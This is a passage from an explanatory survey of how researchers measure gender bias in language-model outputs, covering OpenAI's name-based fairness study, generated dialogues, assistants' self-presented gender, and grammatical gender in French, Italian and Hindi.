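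Telling the judge who got which answer and asking whether the difference was harmful would have been simpler, but it produced more false alarms. A judge that is given the names can find a stereotype in almost any difference. If a woman gets a shorter explanation than a man, the judge may interpret it as assuming she couldn't follow the details, and if she gets a longer one, as assuming she needed more help. Mickel and colleagues' word lists have a similar weakness. A judge that isn't given the names has to pick one direction before the researchers check it, and a difference with no clear direction is more likely to get the verdict "neither".

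Language models often favour an option because of its position, so Eloundou and colleagues also showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose that, purely because of the order, a judge calls giving the first answer to women harmful in 6% of pairs and giving the second answer to women harmful in 2%. If the woman's answer always came first, the forward rate would be 6%, the reverse rate 2% and the net rate 4%, even if names made no difference. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the forward and reverse rates both average 4%, and the net rate is zero.

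Subtracting the reverse rate removes other false alarms in the same way, if they are equally common in both directions. But it can't correct for stereotypes that the judge misses. If the true forward rate is 1.0% and the true reverse rate is 0.6%, the true net rate is 0.4%. If the judge catches only half of each, the measured net rate would be 0.2%. Very low net rates could therefore mean that the model rarely stereotypes its users, that the judge misses many stereotypes, or both.

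### Agreement with human raters

The researchers checked the judge by giving human raters the same pairs of answers. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the judge agreed with the human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes. Agreement was lower for racial and ethnic stereotypes and for descriptive features, such as whether one answer used simpler language than the other.

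How much 90% agreement tells us about the judge depends on the share of pairs in which people found a harmful stereotype. If that share were only 5%, a judge that always answered "neither" would agree with people 95% of the time without detecting any stereotypes. If it were half, 90% agreement would be strong evidence that the judge can recognise stereotypes.

The judge found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. This could mean that the racial associations of names affected the answers less than their gender associations did. It could also mean that the judge missed more of the racial stereotypes, given the weaker agreement on race. OpenAI accepts that the judge needs to become more accurate and that researchers need a better definition of a harmful stereotype.

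The human raters saw only public conversations. This protected users' privacy, but it leaves open whether the judge is equally accurate on private ones. People who know that researchers may publish their conversations might make different requests than people who believe they are talking in private, and the judge could be more accurate on one kind of request than the other.

GPT-4o may also share biases with the six models it judged, because the same company made them all. If the company's training led those models to treat some pattern as normal, GPT-4o may fail to flag it. Comparing its judgments with those of human raters helps somewhat, since people didn't go through that training, but they have blind spots of their own.

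### Results

On a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Accuracy was also similar for all groups of names, as was the rate of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The rates were much higher for stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net rate above 2% in story writing, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. "Write a story" led to a harmful stereotype more often than any other request that OpenAI tested, and open-ended tasks with long answers generally had higher rates than other tasks.

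This is unsurprising, because the user's name can hardly affect a correction to a spreadsheet formula, but it can affect a story, where the model is free to choose the hero, occupation and plot. A random sample of requests includes many like the spreadsheet correction, so the overall figure of 0.1% understates the problem in stories, and the figures for story writing are a better guide.

A net rate, which is the forward rate minus the reverse rate, doesn't show how often a pair of stories looked stereotyped. A net rate of 2% could come from a forward rate of 2% and a reverse rate of zero, in which case stereotyped pairs would be rare but nearly all due to the name. It could also come from a forward rate of 12% and a reverse rate of 10%, in which case stereotyped pairs would be common and most would be due to chance.

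OpenAI also writes that less than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. That percentage covers only cases in which the name made a difference, so it is not comparable with the 0.1% of all cases. In one harmless example from OpenAI's summary, two users typed only "hi", and the model asked Jack how it was going and Jill how her day was going.

Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. If the forward rate is 1.0% and the reverse rate is 0.9%, the net rate is 0.1%. If each pair scores 1 when it is forward, −1 when it is reverse and 0 otherwise, the variance of one score is about 0.019, so the standard error of the average over N pairs is √(0.019/N). To tell 0.1% from zero with 95% confidence, the standard error has to be about 0.05%, which takes around 76,000 pairs. This is one reason the researchers used millions of requests. The studies of workers and animals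 needed far fewer stories because the differences they measured were tens of percentage points.

A rate of 0.1% is too low for any user to notice, but over a million requests it would add up to 1,000 more pairs that match a stereotype than pairs that reverse one. OpenAI gives this as its reason for measuring such rare patterns.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues also compared the finished models with versions of the same models from before reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that adjusts a model towards answers that earn higher ratings. The biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage.

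Like the studies of OLMo, this one compares stages of the same model, so it is better evidence about post-training than Chen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 XL with GPT-4o. However, OpenAI doesn't publish its checkpoints, so outside researchers can't repeat the study.

This result has two possible explanations. The models may have learned to ignore a name when it has nothing to do with the request, or their answers may have become more uniform. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, a model gives the education answer to 70% of women and 50% of men who ask about ECE. If training then rewards answers that cover both meanings, nearly everyone will get the same answer and the net rate will fall close to zero, even though nobody trained the model to change how it handles names. Users would benefit either way, but in the second case the bias could return on requests for which the model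 has no standard answer.

The result is also compatible with the studies in which post-training raised the share of female protagonists. Those studies measured how often a model writes about women when it has no information about the user. A model could start writing about women much more often while its stories depend less on whether the user is called Ashley or Brian.

### Listing the differences

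The net rate measures only what the judge labels harmful, and it doesn't describe the differences. Eloundou and colleagues therefore developed a second method, an algorithm that lists differences in plain English.

The algorithm first shows the language model a sample of paired answers to the same kind of request and has it propose features that might distinguish the answers for female names from those for male names, such as "has a female protagonist". It then merges proposals that mean the same thing. Next, the model compares further pairs and labels which answer in each pair shows a given feature more strongly. The algorithm keeps a feature only if the labels differ between female and male names by more than chance would explain.

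Suppose a model writes 1,000 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair for a user with a female name and the other for a user with a male name. In 700 pairs, both protagonists have the same gender. In 190 pairs, only the user with a female name gets a heroine, and in 110, only the user with a male name does. If names made no difference, the 300 mixed pairs would split about evenly, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √300, or about 17.3. The actual gap is 80, or 4.6 standard deviations, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

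The separate test is necessary because a language model asked to describe the difference between two sets of texts will nearly always describe one, even if the sets differ only by chance. As with word lists, testing many candidates also requires a stricter threshold, which the gap in the example would easily pass.

Unlike Lucy and Bamman's fixed word lists, the algorithm can find differences that nobody thought to look for. Its weakness is that people agreed less with the model's labels for such features than with its judgments about gender stereotypes. For a vague feature such as a "warmer tone", the difference may be statistically significant without being anything a reader would call warmth. A protagonist's gender is much clearer, so the labels for it are probably more reliable.

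Across all tasks, the algorithm found occasional differences in the answers' tone, language complexity and level of detail. In story writing, users with female-sounding names got female protagonists more often than users with male-sounding names did.

### Is a matching hero a problem?

OpenAI lists this among the differences that some users might welcome and others might not. Many people enjoy reading about a hero who resembles them, and someone who asks for a story without describing the hero leaves the choice to the model.

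But a name is a poor guide to what a user wants. A mother called Ashley may be asking for a story for her son. Matching the main character's gender to the user's name also means that boys and men read fewer stories about women. Gillespie's argument that representation matters for people outside the represented group applies here.

Matching the protagonist's gender to the user's name adds to the rate of harmful stereotypes only if the judge labels it harmful. Given a brave heroine for Amanda and an equally brave hero for John, the judge may label neither story harmful, and the pair then counts as neither forward nor reverse. A model could match the protagonist to the user in every story and still have a net rate near zero. The list of differences is therefore more useful than the headline rate for studying protagonists.

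Matching also makes gender shares harder to interpret. Suppose that 70% of protagonists are women when the user has a female name and 50% are when the user has a male name. If half of the users have female names, the overall share is 60%, which matches neither group's stories. A study that sends prompts without a name measures a third case, the anonymous user, and its result could fall between the other two or outside them.

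### What the test leaves out

The largest part of the data is private conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the main results. Even the researchers worked from the trends the judge reported, without reading the conversations. But OpenAI published the instructions it gave the judge, so others can run the same test on public conversations or on another company's models.

The requests were in English and used names common in the United States. The study classified names as female or male, so it can't show how a model treats a user who says they are non-binary. In many languages, users also reveal their gender through grammar, even without giving a name.

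A name is only one of the clues a chatbot may have about a user. Users also mention a husband, a pregnancy or a job, and ChatGPT can remember these details. They could have a larger effect than a name because they reveal more about the user, but they are harder to vary one at a time. For example, changing "my husband" to "my wife" in a request changes the user's likely gender, likely sexual orientation or both.

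The study also covered only the reply to a user's first message, although OpenAI was still using a version with longer conversations in 2026. People who write stories with a chatbot often ask for changes or another chapter. A small difference in the opening could grow as the model continues the story with the same hero, or disappear when the user asks for a different one.

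## Generated dialogues and self-reference

When a model writes a conversation, the dialogue can show which characters give orders, apologise or talk the most. To measure this, researchers have to identify the speaker of each line, count each speaker's turns and words, and label what the speaker is doing, such as instructing, asking, apologising or deferring.

Here is an invented office conversation with six lines of speech:

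> "Book the large meeting room for Friday morning," said David, the manager. "I'm sorry, I think the sales team has it," said Laura, his assistant. "Ask them to move." "I could ask, but would you mind if I offered them Monday?" "Fine. And send me the agenda by noon." "Of course. I'll do my best, and thank you."

| | David | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3 | 3 |
| Words | 20 | 30 |
| Share of words | 40% | 60% |
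| Uses of "I", "me" and "my" | 1 | 6 |
| Uses per 100 words | 5 | 20 |
| Instructions | 3 | 0 |
| Apologies | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for permission | 0 | 1 |

Laura speaks more, but David gives all the instructions, so using share of words to measure power would wrongly identify Laura as the person in charge.

Only the first two lines name their speaker. If a program wrongly gave "Ask them to move" to Laura and then kept alternating, David would have 29 words and Laura 21, and both would use "I", "me" and "my" about 14 times per 100 words. That one mistake would reverse the difference in word count and erase the difference in self-reference. Asking the model for a script, with a name before each line, avoids the problem.

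Labelling the acts is harder than counting words. Laura's question about Monday is a request for permission, but in asking it she also replaces David's plan with a better one. Labelling by keyword is less reliable than reading the line. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that chatbots apologised more often than their users, but mostly because their refusals contained the word "sorry".

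### Who talks, and to whom

Women may speak a small share of the words in a story because their lines are short or because the cast includes few women. *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the two causes in comics by human authors. In American comics from 1938 to 1956, women spoke 15.7% of the words, mainly because artists drew few of them. The women's speech balloons were about as long as the men's, at 14.2 and 13.7 words. In a collection of later Japanese manga, women spoke 40.3% of the words.

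*You Talkin to Me?* (2026) counted who speaks to whom in film screenplays. Of 2,532 exchanges, 40.2% were from a man to a man and only 6.7% from a woman to a woman. Women spoke in about a third of the exchanges and were addressed in about a third, so if gender had no effect on who addressed whom, about 11% would have been between women. The shortfall may be partly because a scene with only one woman can't contain a conversation between women. Men also addressed men a little less than this calculation predicts. Figures like these could serve as a reference distribution for generated scripts.

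A character's role affects how much they speak, and models can exaggerate this. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) examined generated conversations between children and their caregivers. When the child was meant to be two years old, the adult's turns were far too long and the child's were shorter than a real toddler's. If models exaggerate the difference between managers and assistants in the same way, an effect of rank could be mistaken for an effect of gender in a study where the manager is always a man.

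The choice of model also affects the dialogue. When models played patients for *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 words per response and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0, both more than people playing the same role. Every model also used fewer interjections, such as "um" and "oh", than the people, who averaged 1.12 per turn. A study that used such words to measure hesitancy might find little hesitancy in either female or male generated characters.

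### First-person pronouns

A 2008 analysis of more than 14,000 texts from 70 studies found that women used more words about psychological and social processes, while men referred more to objects and impersonal topics. Most differences were small, but they were larger when people had more freedom over what to say. Several studies have also found that women use "I", "me" and "my" more often than men.

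Status has a similar effect. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker, Graesser and colleagues, 2014) linked lower rank to a focus on oneself and higher rank to a focus on others, based on five experiments and analyses. According to *The Powerless I* in The American Scholar, high-status people used "I", "me" and "my" less and "you", "we" and "us" more, both in person and in writing. This held whether the researchers assigned the ranks or studied existing ones, as in emails between a student and a professor.

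A high rate in Laura's lines could therefore reflect her gender, her rank or both. These invented rates per 100 words show how the two can become confused:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 5 | 4 |
| Assistants | 9 | 8 |

Women use one more first-person pronoun per 100 words than men of the same rank. But if 80% of the women are assistants, 80% of the men are managers, and everyone speaks equally often, the overall rates are 8.2 for women and 4.8 for men. Most of that 3.4 gap comes from the jobs the model gave to women and men.

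First-person pronoun rates also overlap with speech-act labels. An order like "Ask them to move" has no stated subject, while an apology usually starts with "I'm". A character who apologises a lot will therefore have a high pronoun rate, and a study that reports both results partly counts the same thing twice. Psychologists interpret a person's pronoun rate as a sign of where their attention is. An invented character has no attention, so a high rate shows only that the model has reproduced a pattern in human language.

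No published figures appear to exist for first-person pronoun rates by speaker gender in generated dialogues. A researcher could test this by generating the same office conversation in four versions, covering every combination of a female or male manager with a female or male assistant. The effect of gender is the difference in pronoun rate between women and men of the same rank. Measuring it would take a lot of text, because the differences in human language are small. An 80% chance of distinguishing 7 pronouns per 100 words from 6 would require roughly 9,500 words from each group, or more than 300 conversations as long as Laura and David's. The true number is probably higher, because the words within a conversation aren't independent.

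### Harm in polite conversations

Word counts can also miss harmful content in a calm conversation. *They are uncultured* (Dammu, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such content in conversations about hiring. The study covers race and caste, not gender, but it is an early example of judging whole dialogues.

Each prompt opened a conversation between two colleagues, both white or both Brahmin, about a job applicant who was Black or Dalit, and the model wrote the rest. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and several small Llama 2 and Vicuna models, produced 1,920 conversations about applicants for four occupations.

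GPT-4 Turbo then checked each conversation for seven kinds of harm: stereotyping the applicant, doubting the group's morality, doubting its competence, claiming that the group threatened the colleagues' safety and resources, claiming that it threatened their values, belittling the group, and reducing the applicant's chance of getting the job.

At least one kind of harm appeared in 68.9% of the conversations about caste and 47.8% of those about race. The conversations GPT-4 Turbo generated rarely contained any. Standard software missed most of the harm. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, mostly gave scores below the threshold for human review, and another program rated the conversations as moderately to highly polite.

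Three experts labelled 100 of the conversations to check the judge, which matched their labels 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the kind of harm. These figures are probably a little too high, because Dammu and colleagues tried 31 sets of instructions for the judge and chose the one that performed best on the same 100 conversations, so part of its success may have been luck.

The opening lines also mentioned the applicant's race or caste, so the results show what the models wrote after the subject had come up, and can't show how often they would mention it unprompted. A version about gender could use the same opening for a female and a male applicant, so that any difference in harm would be due to gender.

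### Gender in generated dialogues

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, asked GPT models for two lines of dialogue between a woman or a man and another woman or man. They collected 100 dialogues for each pairing in each of six languages and sorted them by topic. These are GPT-4's results in English:

| Topic | Woman to woman | Woman to man | Man to woman | Man to man |
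|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and general | 28% | 32% | 60% | 15% |
| Appearance | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hobbies | 18% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Career | 43% | 7% | 11% | 58% |
| Complaints | 0% | 39% | 7% | 6% |
| Affection | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Family and housework | 2% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Women complained to men far more often than men complained to women, but never complained to other women. Careers came up in about half of same-gender conversations and in fewer than one in eight mixed ones. Averaging the career figures over listeners would give 25% for women and 34.5% for men, which hides the much larger effect of whether the speaker and listener share a gender.

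In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 41% to 51% of the conversations between women were about appearance, compared with 9% in English. Some other differences between languages are less certain. In Japanese, for example, women complained to men in 6% of the dialogues and men to women in 2%, a gap that could easily arise by chance with 100 dialogues each.

Two lines of dialogue are also too few to show who gets their way. In one of the published examples, a woman complains that a man has forgotten her birthday, and he apologises. In the invented office conversation, a woman apologises to a man, so a study that counts apologies needs more than one setting.

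In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) studied how the recipient's gender affects the messages that models write. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, for messages such as one asking a coworker to swap shifts. Each of the 150 prompts had two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender. GPT-4o compared the two resulting messages on 19 features and scored each feature from −3 to 3, with positive scores meaning that the message to the woman had more of it.

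As in OpenAI's test of user names, the judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to cancel out any preference for the message that came first.

Across the models, messages to women were consistently more polite, affectionate and focused on relationships, while those to men were more direct and focused on getting something done. When Llama 3.3 invited a brother to learn a language, it mentioned careers and gaining a skill, but for a sister it mentioned "quality time". The brother's message began "Hey bro". Such openings reveal the recipient's gender to the judge, whose own stereotypes could then affect the scores, so Pauli and colleagues also checked their findings with other methods.

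The total used to compare models is the sum of the absolute values of 19 averages, one for each feature's scores over the prompts. Chance differences add to this total, so it can't be zero in practice. With 150 prompts and scores that typically vary by 1 point, chance would produce a total of about 1.2. The features also overlap, so a single warm sentence can raise the scores for affection, communion and relationships. GPT-5's total for messages was significantly larger than GPT-4.1's. This is useful for ranking the two models but is a poor measure of how different the messages would seem to a reader.

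*Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) compared generated consultations with real ones. In the generated dialogues, doctors were more directive with male patients, and female patients asked for more reassurance. These differences were mostly no more than 3 or 4 percentage points in the dialogues set in the United States, and larger in others. In real consultations from India, the differences were small or went the other way, with male patients seeking more reassurance. The comparison isn't exact, because patients in real consultations can differ in illness as well as gender, but it is better evidence that a model has added a stereotype than a difference in generated text alone.

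In all these studies, one model writes everything a speaker says, and often both sides of the conversation. *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (2024) instead gave each character a separate copy of the model, along with a name and a gender. The characters privately decided who should do which task, discussed it for two rounds and then decided again. Comparing the two decisions can show whether discussion strengthens or weakens a stereotype. Longer conversations also need a label for each turn, because an average over the whole conversation can hide changes. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found that social bias can first appear late in a conversation, and can return after disappearing.

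### How an assistant refers to itself

In a chat with an assistant, the model is itself one of the speakers. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had a simulated user hold 960 conversations with each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. All four used first-person pronouns in more than half of their messages.

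The share of messages that contain "I", "me" or "my" depends on length as well as style. If one word in 100 is one of these pronouns, about 39% of 50-word messages will contain at least one, compared with 87% of 200-word messages. A rate per 100 words would be fairer for comparing a brief assistant with a talkative one.

An assistant can also seem to have a gender without claiming one. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 people in the United States each had five three-minute conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 in October 2026. The researchers secretly told the model how masculine or feminine to be, on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants then rated it on the same scale.

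When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, 3. Fadaei and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how people would rate the models without any instruction about gender. Women rated these conversations as slightly more masculine than men did, but the p-value was 0.047, which is weak evidence when a study compares the two groups at several points on the scale.

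Models told to be feminine wrote longer replies, with interjections like "aww" and words like "sweetie". Models told to be masculine wrote shorter, more direct replies. The topic also affected how masculine or feminine a model seemed. One participant rated a model with the "very feminine" instruction as slightly masculine because its replies showed knowledge of mixed martial arts.

*HumT DumT* (2025) used a computed score for how human-like a text sounds. In text from language models, a more human-like tone was associated with femininity, warmth and low social status. These associations are hard to compare with the ratings in the chat experiment, which came from asking people about a conversation they had just had.

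In Fadaei and colleagues' experiment, participants couldn't ask the assistant about its gender. No one appears to have published counts of how often current assistants claim or deny a gender when asked. Researchers could test this by asking in several ways, both at the start of a conversation and after several turns, and sorting the answers into female, male, another gender, no gender and no clear answer. The later turns are important because Ibrahim and colleagues found that most of the human-like behaviours they studied often first appeared after the opening reply. The test would also need many conversations, because an assistant that never claims a gender in 300 of them could still have a true rate as high as 1%.

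### When "I" has a gender

In some languages, an assistant may have to choose a gender to talk about itself. In French, "sorry" is "désolé" if the speaker is a man and "désolée" if the speaker is a woman. In Polish, "I did" is "zrobiłem" for a man and "zrobiłam" for a woman. Japanese has several words for "I", some associated with women or men. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that changing this word was enough to change the gender people perceived in ChatGPT.

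*The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (Dawidek, 2026) reports that models often copy the user's gendered forms or switch gender within a conversation, but gives no counts. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied how speech translation software picks a gender for words that describe the speaker. The software used words like "I" to connect those descriptions to the sound of the speaker's voice. It relied more on this connection when choosing feminine forms, and more on its built-in bias when choosing masculine ones. A text-only chatbot has no voice to go by, but it may have a similar masculine default.

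No published study appears to have measured which grammatical gender assistants use for themselves. Researchers could send the same requests in French with masculine, feminine or no clues to the user's gender, then correct the assistant so that it has a reason to apologise. They could classify each reply as masculine, feminine, both (as in "désolé·e") or unmarked, since an assistant can avoid the choice by writing "toutes mes excuses" ("all my apologies").

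Requests that give no clue to the user's gender would show the assistant's default, and the others would show whether it copies the user's gender. Suppose it uses feminine forms for itself in 10% of replies when the user gives no clue, 8% when the user is a man and 45% when the user is a woman. Its default is rarely feminine, but it uses feminine forms 37 percentage points more often with women than with men. Checking several replies in the same conversation would show whether it also switches between gendered forms within a conversation.

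French speakers also use masculine forms when they don't know someone's gender, so the masculine "désolé" ("sorry") doesn't prove that an assistant is presenting itself as a man. A model might output "désolé" in one reply and a statement that it has no gender in the next. A study should therefore ask the assistant about its gender in the same conversations and report both its answers and the grammatical forms it uses.

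## Text in languages that mark gender in grammar

In an English story, the pronouns usually show whether the protagonist is a woman or a man. In French, Italian and Hindi, every noun has a grammatical gender, and articles, adjectives or verbs change form to match. A program that counts "he" and "she" in English therefore can't simply count their translations in these languages.

French pronouns agree with nouns, and a noun's gender may differ from that of the person it refers to. "Personne" (person) is feminine, so a writer who introduces a man as "une personne" may go on to call him "elle" (she). Possessives agree with the noun that follows them, so in the story about the engineer at the dam, Daniel would be "son assistant" whether the engineer was a woman or a man.

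A masculine form may also say nothing about gender. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, give this example:

| Les | étudiants | ont participé | à l'atelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (plural) | students (masculine) | took part | in the workshop |

The French masculine plural "les étudiants" ("the students") can refer to a group of men or to a mixed group. The second use is called a masculine generic. A masculine generic can also refer to a single person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, so a masculine job title in French is weaker evidence that the person is a man than "he" is in English.

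In Hindi, "vah" means both "he" and "she", and gender often appears in the verb instead. A woman says "karti hun" for "I do" and a man says "karta hun". But in the past tense, a verb with an object usually agrees with the object. The next example comes from the diary of an invented female babysitter, which Llama 3.3 wrote for Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*:

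| Maine | unhen | chaval ka dudh | diya |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | to them | rice milk (masculine) | gave (masculine) |

The verb is masculine because milk is masculine, and a program that used it to infer the speaker's gender would label her a man. The program could make the opposite mistake with the matching diary by a male babysitter, where none of the verbs agree with him and several are feminine because they agree with words such as "key".

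Kumar and Gautam write in *The Persona Effect*, an earlier thesis on the same experiment, that a Hindi narrator must give a worker a grammatical gender. Many sentences do require this, but the male babysitter's diary avoids it.

### Masculine generics in French

Masculine generics matter because readers may not take them as neutral. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2008 experiment in which people read about groups such as social workers and then judged whether a sentence about women in the group was a sensible continuation. English speakers relied on the job's stereotype. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, tended to think of men even when the job was stereotypically female.

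To find out how often models use these forms, Doyen and Todirascu gave everyday French requests to six models from 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. Of these requests, 10,000 contained no masculine generic, such as a question about whether goldfish can survive in mint syrup. Another 4,556 did contain one, such as a question about how to become a "sauveteur" (lifeguard).

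They built a list of 16,652 French nouns for people and searched the responses for masculine ones. Some of these nouns have other meanings, such as "facteur", which can mean "postman" or "factor". They therefore used GPT-4o mini to check whether each noun referred to a human in context. On 2,013 nouns, its answers agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

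That check doesn't show whether a masculine noun was generic or referred to a particular man. To tell these apart, the researchers used rules, such as discarding texts that contained names. In the first experiment, the rules removed about half of all responses, ranging from 28% of Claude's to 66% of Mistral Small's, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

The researchers compared the models with French speakers who had answered questions on Wikipedia or written answers for Open Assistant, a volunteer project that collected example conversations. These are the results for requests without a masculine generic:

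| Author | Responses with a masculine generic | Same, among responses that mention people | Masculine generics as a share of nouns for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (average) | 27.6% | 73.1% | 56.3% |
| Wikipedia users | 30.9% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Open Assistant volunteers | 22.9% | 73.9% | 64.8% |

The Open Assistant volunteers have the lowest figure in the first column and the highest in the last because only about 31% of their answers mention people, compared with 38% of the models' and 42% of the Wikipedia users' (the first column divided by the second). An answer that doesn't mention people, such as one about goldfish, has no masculine generics regardless of how carefully it is worded.

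In answers that mention people, the models use masculine generics about as often as human writers do. The comparison is rough because only 677 of the 10,000 requests came from the two collections with human answers, so people and models were mostly answering different questions.

When the request contained a masculine generic, the share of responses containing one rose to 78.6% of all responses and 94.7% of those that mentioned people. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since an answer about becoming a lifeguard will probably repeat the user's word for lifeguard. Sending the same question with "sauveteur" and with "sauveteur ou sauveteuse", which names both genders, would show how much the user's wording affects the response.

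The figure is probably also too high because it counts "homme" (man) and "monsieur" (Mr or sir) as generic nouns. "Homme" can mean humanity in general, but "monsieur" refers to a man. They were the second and ninth most common generics in these responses, and together they make up about 16% of all uses of the 15 most common nouns. In the first experiment, "monsieur" isn't among the top 15 and "homme" makes up under 5%, so the error there is probably smaller.

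French writers can avoid masculine generics in two ways. Inclusive forms name both genders, as in "il ou elle" (he or she) or "auteur·ice" (author), and neutral nouns such as "personne" keep the same grammatical gender for everyone. If H is the number of nouns for people, G the number of masculine generics, I the number of inclusive forms and N the number of neutral nouns, Doyen and Todirascu calculate three ratios:

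G/H, I/H and N/H

One model "dominates" another if it is at least as good on all three ratios and better on at least one. Lower is better for G/H, and higher is better for I/H and N/H. A model that no other dominates is Pareto optimal. This method avoids having to decide how many neutral nouns make up for one masculine generic, but a Pareto optimal model doesn't necessarily use fair wording. The Open Assistant volunteers had the worst G/H but were still Pareto optimal because they had the best N/H.

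Inclusive forms made up less than 1% of nouns for people in every case. Llama 3 used the most, but a few were mistakes, such as "Monsieur(e)", which adds a feminine ending to a word whose feminine equivalent is "Madame". The program that searched for these forms would count such a mistake as inclusive. No model used the neutral pronoun "iel" except when explaining pronouns.

### Jobs in English and Italian

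Doyen and Todirascu studied requests that left gender open. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) instead stated a gender and checked whether the model kept to it. They gave nine open models the beginning of a sentence about a worker to complete. The models were Aya Expanse 8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The job titles came from the international classification of occupations and its Italian counterpart. English prompts used "he", "she" or "they", as in "they are a kitchen helper and they are". In Italian, the title itself usually marked gender, as in "avvocato" (masculine), "avvocata" (feminine) and "avvocat*" (neutral) for "lawyer".

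Italian has no widely accepted equivalent of singular "they". Casula and colleagues used an existing neutral title where there was one, and otherwise either added a word like "person" or replaced the ending with an asterisk. The asterisk is fairly common in informal writing online but much less accepted elsewhere. The neutral prompts were therefore often unusual sentences in Italian, though ordinary ones in English, and a model could do worse in Italian just because its training data contained fewer sentences like them.

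Two annotators labelled 4,500 of the completions. No model changed a masculine subject's gender in either language. In English, the models changed almost no feminine subjects and about 2% of neutral ones. In Italian, they changed 9% of feminine subjects and 25% of neutral ones, and about nine in ten of these became masculine. (The paper's text gives an overall Italian rate of 36.6%, which can't be right if the averages for the three genders are 0%, 9% and 25%.)

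For four of the models, the researchers tested a version before and after instruction tuning. These are the shares of Italian completions that changed the subject's gender:

| Model | Feminine, base | Feminine, tuned | Neutral, base | Neutral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 7% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 18% | 14% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 25% | 16% | 50% |

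The tuned versions changed neutral subjects more often in all four pairs. Each percentage is based on about 80 texts, so Gemma's increase from 13% to 20% could be due to chance, but Mistral's is far too large for that. The tuned models also received an extra instruction to complete the sentence, which may have affected the results.

Some of these changes may be masculine generics. Casula and colleagues counted it as misgendering when a model wrote that a woman "aspires to be a foreman". By the same rule, an Italian completion in which a woman hopes to become an "avvocato" would count as an error, although some Italian women use the masculine title for themselves. When a masculine form follows "avvocat*", the label "masculine" does not show whether the model has turned the lawyer into a man or used the traditional form for someone of unknown gender.

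Italian prompts caused another problem that hardly occurred in English. Models often took the subject to be a profession as a whole, an object or an abstract idea instead of a person. This happened in about 28% of completions for feminine titles and 27% for neutral ones, but only 8% for masculine titles. Many feminine titles have a second meaning, such as "la matematica", which can be a female mathematician or mathematics. Unless researchers remove these texts, a study of the words used for women will include descriptions of school subjects and machines.

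The annotators also recorded whether each text emphasised agency or communion. In English, almost all the models used more communal language for women than for men, and the tuned versions generally described women with more agency than the base versions did. In Italian, the tuned versions described feminine and neutral subjects with less agency than the base versions did. Casula and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on English when they train models to avoid bias, but the different neutral prompts and the misread titles could also contribute to the difference between the languages.

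Another test used software to group completions with similar meanings. Texts about the same job were slightly more likely to be grouped together if the workers' gender also matched. The researchers left out the prompts so that gendered words in them wouldn't affect the grouping. This works less well in Italian, where adjectives in the completion still agree with the subject, so the software may have grouped some texts by grammatical gender.

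### Personality in English and Hindi

The same difficulty affects Kumar and colleagues' study, which scored texts by their similarity to gender stereotypes. They asked six models to take the role of a worker in India and write a document, such as a teacher's lesson plan or a taxi driver's ride summary. The models were GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 1B, DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral 8x7B and Falcon Mamba 7B.

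People in India associate 25 of the 50 occupations with men and 25 with women. The worker was a woman or a man with one of 18 personality profiles, each describing someone high or low in one of nine traits. Six traits came from HEXACO, a general model of personality that includes agreeableness and emotionality. The other three were the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy.

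The baseline texts gave only an occupation, or an occupation and a gender. Each model therefore wrote (2 × 18 + 3) × 50 × 2 = 3,900 texts across the two languages, and all the models together wrote 23,400.

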